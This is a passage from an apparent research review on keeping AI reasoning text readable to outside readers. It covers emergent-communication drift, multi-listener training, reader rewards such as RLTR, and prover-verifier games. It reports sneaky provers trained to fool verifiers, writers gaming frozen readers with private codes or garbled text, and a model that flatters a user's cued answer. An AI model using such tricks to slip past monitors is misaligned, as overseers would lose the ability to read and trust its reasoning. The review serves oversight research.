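5. Let the partner adjust to the new student, then make a new teacher from that student and repeat.

The student imitates the teacher only briefly, so it should pick up the regular parts of the teacher's language and miss the odd new usages. The method is called "seeded" because the student starts from its previous version rather than from scratch.

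In this version of the game, ordinary joint training halved the English score, from 29.4 to 14.5, while raising the German score from 15.7 to 27.1. Seeded iterated learning kept the English score at 29.4 and raised the German score to 28.3. Freezing the first network also kept the English score at 29.4, but the German score reached only 22.0. An image ranker that had no part in the training served as a held-out reader, and it found the right picture among 20 about as often as before.

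The method has to keep running, however. When Lu and colleagues stopped it and went on with ordinary joint training, the English score started to fall sharply. Some sentences were also bad. The final speaker described a man climbing a rock wall as "a man that the datawall of the datad".

The main alternative to seeded iterated learning was supervised self-play, which combines playing the game with training on human examples. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) named the method and found that the human examples should come first. In the translation game, a well-chosen mixture of game play and human examples scored about as well as seeded iterated learning. Later that year, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) found that the English of agents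 trained with supervised self-play collapsed after about 150,000 steps, around the time the game and the human examples began pushing the weights in opposite directions. The collapse was prevented by combining the two methods into one in which the teacher learned from the game and the human examples together, while the student only imitated the teacher.

The same follow-up found that a speaker trained by seeded iterated learning gave human translations a much lower probability than one trained by supervised self-play did. This is a small real example of the problem with Sullivan and Koller's definition, by which the first speaker had drifted further even though its own sentences scored well as English.

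Seeded iterated learning tests whether a copy of the speaker can learn its language quickly, not whether an outsider can understand it. The imitation stage may remove an inconsistent habit, but it would probably preserve a consistent one. If the warehouse inspector always wrote "has a leak" when no supervisor was around, the next student could learn that rule as easily as any rule of English.

### A frozen reader for whole passages

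More recent work uses text instead of pictures. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could learn grammar by being understood, as a child might. A speaker model reads a passage and writes a summary. A frozen listener then answers a question about the passage from the summary alone, and the speaker's reward depends on how closely that answer matches the correct one. Both models are tiny by current standards, at about 60 million parameters, but the experiment applies the sole-reader arrangement to ordinary prose.

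Stöpler and colleagues first checked whether the reward favours grammatical text. They gave the listener damaged passages, and its answers got worse as they scrambled more words or deleted more text. But when they removed only stop words, such as "the" and "of", it answered almost as well as before. So the reward gave the speaker a reason to keep word order, but little reason to keep the stop words that make English easy for people to read.

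Speakers with little prior training never improved their reward and soon wrote nonsense. Pretrained speakers did improve, mostly by writing more. Their summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to over 70%. To discourage copying, Stöpler and colleagues subtracted a penalty for length:

score = (1 − λ) × match between the answers − λ × (summary length ÷ passage length)

At λ = 0.5 and above, the summaries became shorter and more telegraphic. Penalising surprisal (how improbable the text is to the listener) instead of length greatly reduced this effect. A frozen reader can therefore provide two useful signals: whether it can use the text, and whether the text looks normal to it. The length result also matters for chains of thought, where developers often penalise length. A reader that barely needs function words won't stop the writer from dropping them.

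No version improved the speaker's grammar. This is weak evidence about what longer training would do, because the runs lasted only 240 steps and the speaker's score on the grammar test started near chance. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with a small model trained on conversations between children and adults. In one experiment, the model was rewarded for replies to which a frozen teacher model assigned high probability. The reward rose, but the model became slightly worse at telling a child's real reply from a random one and at a simple grammar test.

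### From captions to long reasoning

These games show that a co-trained pair can attach a private meaning to a true English sentence, and that a speaker can succeed with a frozen listener while becoming harder for people to understand. Neither result seems to depend on the networks being small, but the sizes of the effects might. Lazaridou and colleagues' captioners had a vocabulary of 2,685 words and wrote at most 25 words at a time. A larger reader can interpret far more ordinary language, which should leave fewer accidental quirks to exploit, but it can also read compressed text that people can't, as Zhu and colleagues found.

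Image games are also unusually easy to check, because the picture shows whether a caption is true and human captions show what a normal description looks like. A chain of thought thousands of tokens long often has no such reference. A reader needs most of a caption's words to identify the picture, but may need only a few lines of a long chain to reach the answer. In that case, a reward based on the reader's answer does little to keep the other lines readable.

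The speakers that people understood best are also the hardest to scale up. A reranker that picks from 20 captions can make a caption at most 20 times as likely as it was under the frozen captioner. That is enough to choose between two cartoons, but if a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, 20 attempts will almost never include a solution. Lazaridou and colleagues expect reranking to work poorly with general language models, whose samples may not suit the task. Training a model to reason usually changes the weights that produce the text. Speakers whose captioners were changed this way did worse with people than the original captioner, even with a frozen listener.

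## Small-agent experiments with many listeners

A speaker trained with one frozen listener can learn to write nonsense that no other listener understands. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest example. In its referential game, the speaker describes one of three pictures of simple coloured shapes. The researchers taught the listeners the game using correct captions such as "blue circle", then froze them. The speaker started with no language and learned only by raising the probability that the listener assigned to the right picture.

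When the speaker could use only the 15 tokens that appear in the captions, it succeeded 99% of the time with its training listener and 80% of the time with a held-out listener that had learned from different games. Wang and colleagues then let it use all of the roughly 51,000 tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model. The speaker still succeeded 98% of the time with its training listener, and 94% on new sets of pictures. With a held-out listener, it succeeded about 36% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Only 1% of the tokens it wrote appeared in the captions.

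A language model in training is unlikely to fail this badly, because it starts out writing English and this speaker did not. The speaker also got unusually detailed feedback, because the training signal passed back through the listener's network and each update reflected how each token had affected the listener's choice. Reinforcement learning gives the writer only a score. The performance of Lazaridou and colleagues' speakers, which started from human captions, dropped far less when people replaced the fixed listener.

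### Overconfident listeners

Wang and colleagues blame the listener's overconfidence. A listener that receives gibberish should give each of the three pictures about a third of the probability, but theirs gave nearly all of it to one picture. Most of the 51,000 tokens never appeared in the captions, so the listener's responses to those tokens probably came from its random starting weights. The speaker could find strings that happened to make this listener choose the right picture, but a listener with different starting weights would respond to them differently.

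To fix this, they trained up to 30 listeners separately, on different data and from different starting weights, and froze them all. The speaker's score depended on the average probability that the listeners gave to the right picture. The listeners interpret "blue circle" the same way but differ on gibberish. Suppose a string leads one listener to give the right picture a probability of 1, while the other 29 give it an average probability of ⅓. The overall average is (1 + 29 × ⅓) ÷ 30 ≈ 0.36, barely above the 0.33 for a blank message.

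As the number of listeners grew, the speaker's success with held-out listeners caught up with its success with the training listeners. With 30 listeners, 48% of its tokens came from the captions, up from 1%. The messages were still far from English, since about half the tokens were unrelated to the captions and the messages tended to repeat words.

Wang and colleagues also tried dropout, which takes less compute to produce many listeners. It makes slightly different copies of a single listener by switching off a random part of its network each time. This didn't help. The copies were about as confident about gibberish as the original, and speakers trained with them still failed with held-out listeners. The copies use the same weights, so they mostly have the same accidental responses.

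### When the readers share a weakness

Suppose a random nonsense string has a 10% chance of getting any one reader to give the right answer, and the writer earns the reader reward only if every reader answers correctly. If there are three readers and their weaknesses are independent, the string works on all of them with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Now suppose that 2% of nonsense strings work on every reader, perhaps because the readers learned from similar data. Each reader still falls for 10% of strings overall, and its other weaknesses are independent of everyone else's. The chance that a string works on all n readers is then about

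0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082ⁿ

| Number of readers | Chance of fooling all, with independent weaknesses | Chance of fooling all, with a shared 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 30 | practically zero | 2.0% |

Adding readers doesn't lower the share of nonsense strings that work on all of them below 2%. That 2% matters more than its size suggests, because training reinforces whatever works. A writer that tries 10,000 nonsense strings will find about 200 that work on every reader, and it may need only a few. To lower the share further, the developer has to choose readers that have less in common.

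Researchers have found something like this floor with reward models, which learn from human judgements to score another model's outputs. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared groups of five reward models. In some groups, all five came from one pretrained model and differed only in the random seed for the last stage of training, while in others each member was pretrained separately with its own seed. One test used the reward models to pick the best of many candidate summaries. The chosen summary beat an ordinary one 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a group that shared its pretraining and 90% with a group that didn't.

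Reinforcement learning still produced tricks that worked on every member of the more varied groups. A model trained to be helpful came to write about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers people preferred had that format. Another model's summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that groups of models tend to disagree usefully about borderline cases, but can all make the same mistake on text far from anything in their training data. As a writer's language drifts, it produces more and more text of that kind.

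These groups were not very varied, since all the members had the same architecture and learned from the same corpus. Reward models are also only loosely comparable to readers. A reward model scores a vague quality such as helpfulness, while a reader has to reach a particular answer, and a bias toward lists won't help it do so.

Choosing readers from different companies should lower the floor, but probably not to zero. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, but it was also higher between more accurate models. A developer who picks the best model from each company may therefore get less variety than expected.

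Models from different companies can also understand the same text that looks like noise to people. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) produced such strings, which kept their meaning for two small models. Five other models answered an average of 80% of questions about the strings correctly, compared with 98% on the original text. Part of this success came from ordinary words left in the strings, because the five models got 54% right when they saw the original words shuffled and mixed with stray characters. The remaining 26 points suggest the models have something else in common. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) suggests that unreadable prompts carry over between models because the models have similar architectures and are trained on shared web text.

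### Training whole populations

Wang and colleagues froze all their listeners. In population training, everyone learns. The researchers create many speakers and many listeners and pair them at random for each game, so a private code that works with one partner is of little use with the next. (The similar term "population-based training" is also the name of an unrelated method for tuning hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that developers choose before training.)

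Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, used a small version of this idea to keep agents speaking English. A questioner asks ten questions about a picture it can't see, an answerer replies, and both receive more reward as the questioner's guess about the picture improves. Both agents had already learned from human conversations, but when one questioner and one answerer trained together, their English became incoherent. One question was "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?", and the answer was "you couldn't be late teens, his".

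The researchers then gave one questioner three answerers, or one answerer three questioners, and picked a partner at random for each batch of pictures. They asked 61 people to rank the dialogues of four systems from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The average ranks for the grammar of the questions were:

| Agents | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Before playing the game | 2.16 |
| One questioner, one answerer | 3.67 |
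| One questioner, three answerers | 2.24 |
| Three questioners, one answerer | 1.91 |

Relevance and overall coherence followed a similar pattern. Having several partners on just one side was enough to keep the English about as good as it was before the game, even though every agent continued to learn.

Slower learning could also explain the result. All the systems had the same total amount of training, so when three answerers share the games, each one plays only a third as many and has less time to adapt to the questioner. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of variety.

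Slower listeners seem to help on their own. In *On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022) had agents invent a language for describing objects with four attributes. Population size correlated negatively with each of four measures of language quality, from −0.14 to −0.52. Rita and colleagues suspected that the agents were too alike, so they gave each one a different learning speed. Growing the population from 2 to 20 then raised compositionality, the extent to which similar objects get similar messages, by 22% on average. The languages also varied less from one run to the next.

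Even so, the larger populations never beat the best of the smallest ones, which had fast-learning speakers and slow-learning listeners. Rita and colleagues suggest that large mixed populations help because they are more likely to include very slow listeners, which force speakers to use a more regular language. *Emergent Communication* (2022) similarly found that invented languages generalised better when the researchers limited how far the listener adapted to the speaker.

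A frozen reader is the slowest possible learner, so these results support freezing the reader at least as much as they support adding more readers. But the agents invented their languages from scratch, and a better language in these experiments means a more regular one, which may be no closer to English.

A small population can be enough for agents to agree on what signals mean. In one experiment in *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), three agents trained together from the start. The receiver acted as the sender intended 56% of the time after 100 episodes and 94% after 5,000. When a fourth agent joined, the group settled on a shared set of signals again.

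### Variety on one side or both

A listener that keeps learning can also undo the benefit of a population by learning every speaker's private code. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila et al., 2026) compared two populations of ten agents. In the first, every agent both spoke and listened, while in the second, five agents only spoke and five only listened. Both populations trained until they succeeded 95% of the time at picking out photographs of celebrities. Two agents used the same symbol for the same scene 74% of the time in the first population but 16% of the time in the second, because the listeners there had adapted to each speaker's own language.

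Agents that both speak and listen tend to settle on one language, because what they learn as listeners also shapes how they speak. This still happened with 1,000 agents. But a developer who trains a writer with several readers usually has a divided population, in which the readers only read. If listeners can learn five private codes, they can presumably learn one, so adding more readers that learn alongside the writer may do little to prevent a private code.

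A colour-naming experiment supports this. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) trained one speaker with 1, 5 or 30 listeners. All the agents had first learned colour words from human data, and the listeners kept learning during the game. With more listeners, each word covered a more compact range of colours, as human colour words do. On the researchers' measure of compactness, the speaker scored 0.24 with one listener and 0.31 with 30, while people score 0.32.

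But the words moved further from their human meanings. The average distance between a word's typical colour for the speaker and for people rose from 10.3 before the game to 39.7 after training with one listener and 49.2 after training with 30. Showing the agents more examples of rare colour words before the game helped much more, bringing the distance down to about 28 however many listeners there were. This is a fairly weak test of variety, because the speaker played with the listeners one after another and could adapt to each in turn.

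The most direct evidence on one-sided variety comes from a drawing game. In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) had speakers use 20 straight lines to draw a picture they were shown, such as a handwritten digit. The listener used the drawing to choose among ten pictures. The speaker and listener saw different pictures of the same thing, for example two different handwritten sevens, so the drawing had to convey "seven" rather than the details of one image. Kim trained 16 separate groups of each size, stopping once a group's members understood each other 95% of the time, and then paired speakers with listeners from other groups.

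Agents communicated much more successfully with unfamiliar agents when both came from larger groups. Agents that had communicated only with themselves succeeded with unfamiliar agents 23% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, while agents from groups of 256 succeeded 90% of the time. On a task using small colour photographs of objects and animals, success with unfamiliar agents rose from 16% to 46% as the groups grew to 64 agents. Even agents from the same group succeeded with each other only 60% of the time on that task.

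The agents didn't seem to be memorising a separate code for each partner. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the group's size, but the training needed grew only in proportion to the size. The drawings in larger groups also looked more like the pictures, and the agents who drew the best likenesses tended to do best with strangers.

Kim then varied only one side, having one speaker draw for many listeners or one listener interpret many speakers. Success with strangers improved much more slowly in both cases. Kim concludes that both sides need variety, because otherwise a whole group can adapt to the single agent's habits. That seems bad for a reader reward with many readers, since there is still only one writer.

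The result may not apply to frozen readers. Kim's listeners learned during the game, so they could all learn the single speaker's odd habits, no matter how many of them there were. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the listeners couldn't adapt, and adding more of them did help a single speaker communicate with strangers, even though that speaker started without a language.

Kim's strangers from other one-speaker groups had also each seen only one agent's drawings, so they might fail to understand a good drawing by a different agent. Pretrained language models, by contrast, have learned from text by a huge number of people, so the developer only needs to supply variety among the readers.

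A result from a cooperative cooking game also suggests that variety on one side can be enough. In *PopGen* (2026), a learner trained with eight partners, some of them copies of each other. Its performance with new partners improved as the training partners became more varied, and rose by 34% when the number of distinct partners went from three to four. The learner had to coordinate its actions rather than use language, so this is only a rough parallel.

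More worryingly, Kim also found that the drawings still looked very abstract to people, even in the largest groups. Strangers were therefore succeeding 90% of the time on handwritten digits with drawings that a person might not recognise. Pretrained readers share human language, but they can also read the compressed text from Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek all kept 96% to 98% of their normal accuracy with GPT-5.4's compressions, so a panel of those three readers would hardly have penalised the text. A developer would need human readers or a penalty on improbable text to catch it.

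## Language models trained with a fixed reader in the reward

The closest test of the proposal on a reasoning language model is RLTR ("reinforcement learning with transferable reward"). Lee and colleagues train a model to write partial solutions that a smaller, frozen model can finish.

### How RLTR works

The main experiment uses two models from Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The writer has about 7 billion weights and the reader about 3 billion. Each training example goes through four steps:

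1. The writer works through a maths problem and gives a final answer.
2. A program cuts off the response at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through.
3. The reader receives the problem and the text before the cut, and continues to an answer of its own.
4. The writer earns one reward if its own answer was right and another if the reader's answer was right.

The formula is

total reward = 0.1 × (writer correct) + 1.0 × (reader correct) + format reward

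where the first two brackets are 1 or 0 and the last term encourages the required layout. The reader's success therefore counts ten times as much as the writer's. A solution that works for the writer but leaves the reader stuck earns only 0.1 plus the format reward.

Every cut point in the range is equally likely, so the reader sees the text at the halfway mark two times out of three. The reader never sees the last tenth, which usually contains the final answer, so the writer can't earn the reader reward just by stating the answer at the end.

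Training ran for 150 steps on about 3,000 of the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. For comparison, Lee and colleagues also trained the same starting model on the same problems while rewarding only the outcome.

### Better answers, at least with a related reader

The table shows two scores, in percent. Accuracy is the average over single attempts. The majority vote uses the model's most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem.

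| Test | Accuracy before training | Accuracy, outcome-only | Accuracy, RLTR | Vote before training | Vote, outcome-only | Vote, RLTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.0 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 82.6 | 82.2 | 84.2 |
| GSM8K (easier) | 89.1 | 89.4 | 92.0 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 94.2 |
| AMC 2023 (harder) | 46.2 | 52.8 | 53.5 | 60.8 | 61.7 | 67.5 |
| AIME 2024 (hardest) | 9.8 | 11.6 | 14.8 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 21.1 |

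RLTR scored higher in every comparison, but mostly by a small margin. AIME has only 30 problems and AMC only 40, so the gain in the AIME vote amounts to less than one problem. On MATH-500, another table in the study lists the outcome-only model's accuracy as 76.8 rather than 76.2, which would reduce the gain from 0.8 points to 0.2. The abstract reports a gain of 3.6 points for the vote over 64 attempts, but that figure is for 16 attempts, and the gain over 64 is 2.0 points.

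The heavy weight on the reader reward seems to matter. When the two rewards had equal weight, the vote over 64 attempts scored 82.0, no better than with outcome-only training.

Running the reader adds about 7% to the computation in each RLTR step, but RLTR needed only 40 steps to reach the accuracy that outcome-only training reached after 100. RLTR also preserved more variety than outcome-only training. Before training, the writer solved 95.2% of the MATH-500 problems at least once in 64 attempts. Outcome-only training lowered this to 92.2%, and RLTR lowered it to 95.0%.

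The result closest to readability is what Lee and colleagues call transferability. They cut each solution at 70% and counted how often the frozen reader finished it correctly. This rate kept rising under RLTR, as expected, since training rewarded that reader's success. Under outcome-only training, the rate fell late in the run even though the writer's accuracy held steady, so its solutions had become harder for another model to use. This second result is more informative because the writer had never trained with the reader.

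### A reader from another family

Two Qwen models of different sizes are hardly "differently built". Lee and colleagues also trained the Qwen writer with a smaller Qwen reader and with a reader from Llama, Meta's family of models. These are the results on MATH-500:

| Reader | Accuracy | Vote over 4 | Vote over 16 | Vote over 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (outcome-only) | 76.2 | 78.2 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
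| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 77.6 | 79.6 | 82.4 | 82.8 |
| Qwen, 3 billion weights | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.8 | 84.2 |
| Llama, 3 billion weights | 74.0 | 78.4 | 81.2 | 82.0 |

With the Llama reader, the gain in the 64-attempt vote disappeared and accuracy fell below that of outcome-only training. The reader's weakness at maths might explain this, because a reader that often fails for reasons unrelated to the writer's text gives the writer a noisy reward. Even a larger Llama model, with 8 billion weights, solved only 24.8% of these problems before training, compared with 71.0% for the Qwen writer. Size doesn't explain the result, because a Qwen reader half the size of the Llama reader did better.

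But the same Llama reader helped a Llama writer in one respect. When Lee and colleagues used it to train the 8-billion-weight Llama model, the vote over 64 attempts reached 63.4, compared with 59.8 for outcome-only training. Accuracy rose from 24.8 to 45.0, less than the 50.0 reached with outcome-only training. So the match between writer and reader probably matters as well as the reader's skill, although the Llama writer also had much more room to improve. Some of the gain in the main experiment may come from habits that Qwen models share, such as how they lay out a solution, and a reader that shares those habits is a poor substitute for an outside reader.

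However, these scores only measure answers. Lee and colleagues didn't measure whether the writer trained with the Llama reader became easier for Llama or any third model to follow. The writer's text could have become more readable while its answers got slightly worse, and a developer who wants to monitor the model might accept that trade.

RLTR also leaves open most of the questions about drift and hidden messages. The study had no human readers, no search for hidden messages and no test with readers from families not used in training. It compares the text itself only once, in a pair of correct solutions, where the one from outcome-only training contains an inconsistent step. There may also have been little drift to prevent, because the runs were short and the writer could already solve most of MATH-500. Sullivan and Koller found that drift arises when outcome-only training uses tasks that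 are new to the model.

### Readers that can manage without the text

RLTR's reader is given both the problem and the partial solution, so it can sometimes ignore the partial solution and start from scratch. Suppose the reader solves a problem 60% of the time alone and 70% of the time with a clear partial solution. If the writer makes four clear attempts and four garbled ones, the garbled attempts will together earn at least as much reader reward as the clear ones about 53% of the time. Training can still favor clear writing over many problems, but slowly. If the reader solves the problem only 20% of the time alone, the 53% drops to 11%. A reader reward therefore works best on problems that the reader can solve with help but rarely alone.

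A reader can also succeed because the text gives away the answer. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) ran into this problem in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, where a writer receives a question and its solution and must write an explanation connecting them. Part of the writer's reward is the log-probability that a frozen student model assigns to the solution given the explanation. The other part is a KL penalty that compares the writer with the student instead of with an earlier copy of the writer. It penalises any step to which the student assigns low probability when it isn't given the solution.

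When Cetin and colleagues removed the penalty, the writer just repeated the solution. They then trained new models on the explanations and tested them on hard maths and science questions. Models trained on the full method's explanations averaged 49.5%, compared with 39.2% for the same model without this training. Models trained on explanations written without the penalty averaged 34.1%, so training on the text that scored best with the frozen reader was worse than no training. However, the writer and the student were both Qwen models, so text that is natural to the student may not seem natural to outsiders.

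### Reasoning that stands alone

Yu and colleagues avoid both problems with a score that hides the answer and checks whether the reasoning is enough without the question. They also measure whether the writer uses its own reasoning, by cutting the reasoning off after each token and checking how much the writer's probability for its final answer differs from its probability after the full text.

Outcome-only training lowered this second measure on 19 of the 40 tasks. On 18 tasks it ended close to zero, meaning the writer's answer was in effect fixed before it started reasoning. Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended low, it did about as well as it had with reasoning, or slightly better. Where either measure had ended high, reasoning raised accuracy by about 18 percentage points. The text decayed mainly on tasks the writer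 could do without it. In an extreme case, a Llama model's entire reasoning for a number puzzle became "reasoning process here", copied from the instructions in its prompt.

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. One added the verifier's score to the reward, with the same weight as a correct answer. Both measures rose, and accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome-only training. The writer might have gamed the score by restating the question in its reasoning, so the researchers also deleted any paraphrase of the question before scoring, and the improvement remained.

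The verifier was OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and the writer was a Qwen model, so a reader from another model family doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy, although the Llama reader did in RLTR. A likely reason is that gpt-4o-mini is much stronger than that Llama model and makes fewer mistakes that the writer didn't cause. The result comes from a single training run because repeating it would have cost too much in fees. The same verifier provided both the reward and the score, so some of the improvement may be specific to gpt-4o-mini.

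The sample texts show the limits of this reward. On a task that combines operations on hexadecimal numbers, the outcome-only model wrote a vague plan ("First, calculate the multiplication", and so on). The model with the verifier in its reward wrote out specific calculations, got the first step wrong, and arrived at 0x45befea53. It then answered -0xa, which is unrelated to that result. An overseer could spot these errors, which is an improvement on the vague plan, but the working doesn't explain the answer.

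The other remedy is to fine-tune the writer on good examples before reinforcement learning, with no reader in the reward. Yu and colleagues picked eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, collected worked solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini, and trained the writer to imitate the reasoning in them. After reinforcement learning, the verifier's score ended at about 0.65 with 64 examples and 0.75 with 512, compared with less than 0.1 without any. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. A developer with good examples should probably start with this fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning could still make the reasoning less clear later, but it made the reasoning clearer over these runs.

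### Three readers from three families

The best evidence on readers from different families comes from Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*. They cut the writer's reasoning off at 25%, 50% and 75% and give each shortened version to three readers: a Qwen model, Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's Ministral. The writer, also a Qwen or Phi model, earns a point each time a reader reaches the writer's answer, up to a maximum of nine. As with Yu and colleagues' score, the answer doesn't have to be right.

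An OpenAI model not used in training rated how easy the reasoning was to follow. The reader reward raised the Qwen writer's average rating by 1.5 points, from about 93, while outcome-only training lowered it by 2.1. The effect is small, and the rater judged the text without having to use it, but this is some evidence that the benefit extends beyond the readers in the reward.

Sivakumaran and colleagues also added a hint to each question, such as a user's guess at the answer. When the hint changed the writer's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. The reader reward made such mentions about four percentage points more common, but lowered the Qwen writer's accuracy by 3.2 points on average.

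Adding a reward for correct answers didn't fix this. The two rewards seemed to cancel each other out, and after training the Qwen writer was less accurate on three of four tests and less open about hints on all four. RLTR avoids some of this conflict because it rewards the reader only for right answers. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because Yu and colleagues' reward also ignores correctness and didn't lower accuracy. Training with the reader reward first worked when the writer was then fine-tuned on correct final answers, with the reasoning left out of the fine-tuning.

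They then varied the readers, with these results for the Qwen writer on two sets of reasoning problems:

| Readers | Accuracy, BBEH | Accuracy, ZebraLogic | Mentions hint, BBEH | Mentions hint, ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.3 | 32.6 | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| Three families | 33.3 | 35.7 | 59.3 | 70.1 |
| Three instances of the writer's own model | 33.6 | 35.4 | 57.3 | 68.0 |
| One reader, picked at random | 29.2 | 32.0 | 56.1 | 68.5 |

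Using three instances of the writer's own model as readers improved accuracy as much as using three model families, but increased the writer's mentions of hints only about a quarter as much. This fits with RLTR, where related readers were enough to improve the answers. It also suggests that the main benefit of an unrelated reader is more informative reasoning, which RLTR's scores did not capture. However, the differences are small, BBEH had only 120 questions, and the hint rate counts only those where the hint changed the answer.

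Sivakumaran and colleagues also describe a 2025 method by West and colleagues in which a weak frozen model writes some of the tokens during training, so the stronger model has to stay intelligible to it. This is similar to Biddulph's proposal for a frozen planner that takes over partway through.

### Rewarding text that predicts the writer

Hase and Potts report much larger gains from giving the reader a narrower question. They add a cue to the writer's question, such as "I think the answer is no, but what do you think?", and record the writer's reasoning and answer. A frozen reader then predicts what the writer would have answered without the cue. In the main experiments, the writer was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the reader was a large Qwen model.

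A second copy of the reader makes the same prediction from the question and answer alone, to show whether the reasoning helps. Training gives extra weight to reasoning that corrects this copy's mistakes, so reasoning counts for less when the reader could have guessed correctly without it. RLTR could use a similar baseline by subtracting the reader's success rate on the problem alone.

When the reasoning misleads the reader, the original version of the writer rewrites that reasoning until the reader predicts correctly. Most of the training consists of the writer learning from these rewrites rather than by trial and error. This method was about five times faster than reinforcement learning alone, worked better on new cues, and didn't make the reasoning longer.

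On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the share of cue-driven answers that the reader could detect rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The copy without the reasoning didn't improve, so the improvement came from the text. In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's donut and says she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the writer agreed with her and gave its own reasons. After training, it argued that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective".

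The gains didn't extend far beyond this kind of cue. When the two questions differed in more varied ways, the reader's predictions improved by only about two percentage points, and on two of four datasets the improvement came from changes in the answers rather than from the reasoning. Cues that argued against an answer also remained hard to detect. The balanced score for detecting a cue's influence rose only from 53% to 57% for these cues, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer.

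Hase and Potts also tried putting the cue in the second question, so the writer had to explain in advance how a cue would affect it. The writer guessed which cue to discuss, and when it guessed wrong, its reasoning didn't help the reader. Hase and Potts suggest that the method works less well when the writer can't tell what it needs to explain. An overseer looking for unexpected behaviour has the same difficulty, because nobody can write the right question for the reader ahead of time.

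## Language models trained with a reader that also learns

A frozen reader's weaknesses stay the same throughout training, so the writer has plenty of time to find them. A reader that learns can lose its weaknesses, but it can also pick up the writer's private code. Which happens depends largely on what the reader learns from.

### Prover-verifier games

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) sets a writer and a reader from OpenAI's GPT-4 family against each other on school maths problems. The writer, or prover, writes a solution, and the reader, or verifier, usually a much smaller model, scores how convincing it is. The prover is instructed to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover for incorrect ones that do.

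Training proceeds in rounds:

1. A fresh verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The researchers freeze this verifier, and a fresh prover trains against it in both roles.
3. The new prover's solutions join the verifier's examples, and the next round begins.

The verifier is a frozen reader within each round, and in the early rounds the prover learned to fool it. The sneaky prover's wrong solutions eventually scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. When Kirchner and colleagues removed the helpful and sneaky roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, they could train it until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct.

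Retraining the verifier stops the prover from relying on the same trick. Suppose a verifier accepts any solution in which every line ends with a neat equation. If it stayed frozen, that trick would always work. But the next verifier's training examples include many neat solutions marked as wrong, so it has to look for actual errors. The prover then needs a new trick, and over the rounds it took longer and longer to find one. When the verifier had about a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, none of three kinds of attack worked after the first round, even with 8,000 training steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the attacks kept working until round 4.

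A private code is also hard to establish in this game. If the helpful prover started ending its correct solutions with "as required", the next verifier would learn to treat the phrase as a sign of correctness. The sneaky prover would then add it to wrong solutions, and the phrase would no longer distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. This safeguard works only if the sneaky prover imitates the helpful one. When another version of the reward put playing the assigned role ahead of convincing the verifier, the verifiers didn't steadily become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the maths.

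The game has two goals. The first is that the helpful prover's solutions should all be correct and the verifier should accept them. The second is that no prover of the same kind should be able to make the verifier accept a wrong solution. Most reader rewards encourage only something like the first. RLTR, for example, rewards text that leads the reader to the right answer, but it doesn't train the reader to reject misleading text.

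To check whether people could follow the solutions, Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each one was correct. The researchers first tested a prover trained only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer and solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible. The contractors became slower and less accurate as this training went on. With the helpful prover from the game, the contractors became faster and more accurate over the rounds, and by the end they judged its solutions about as well as those the model wrote before reinforcement learning.

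The helpful prover solved more problems than the original model but fewer than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax", and think they may have overestimated it, because their prover had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. A second model could rewrite the working into a clear solution afterwards, but that would be less useful to an overseer who wants to monitor the original working.

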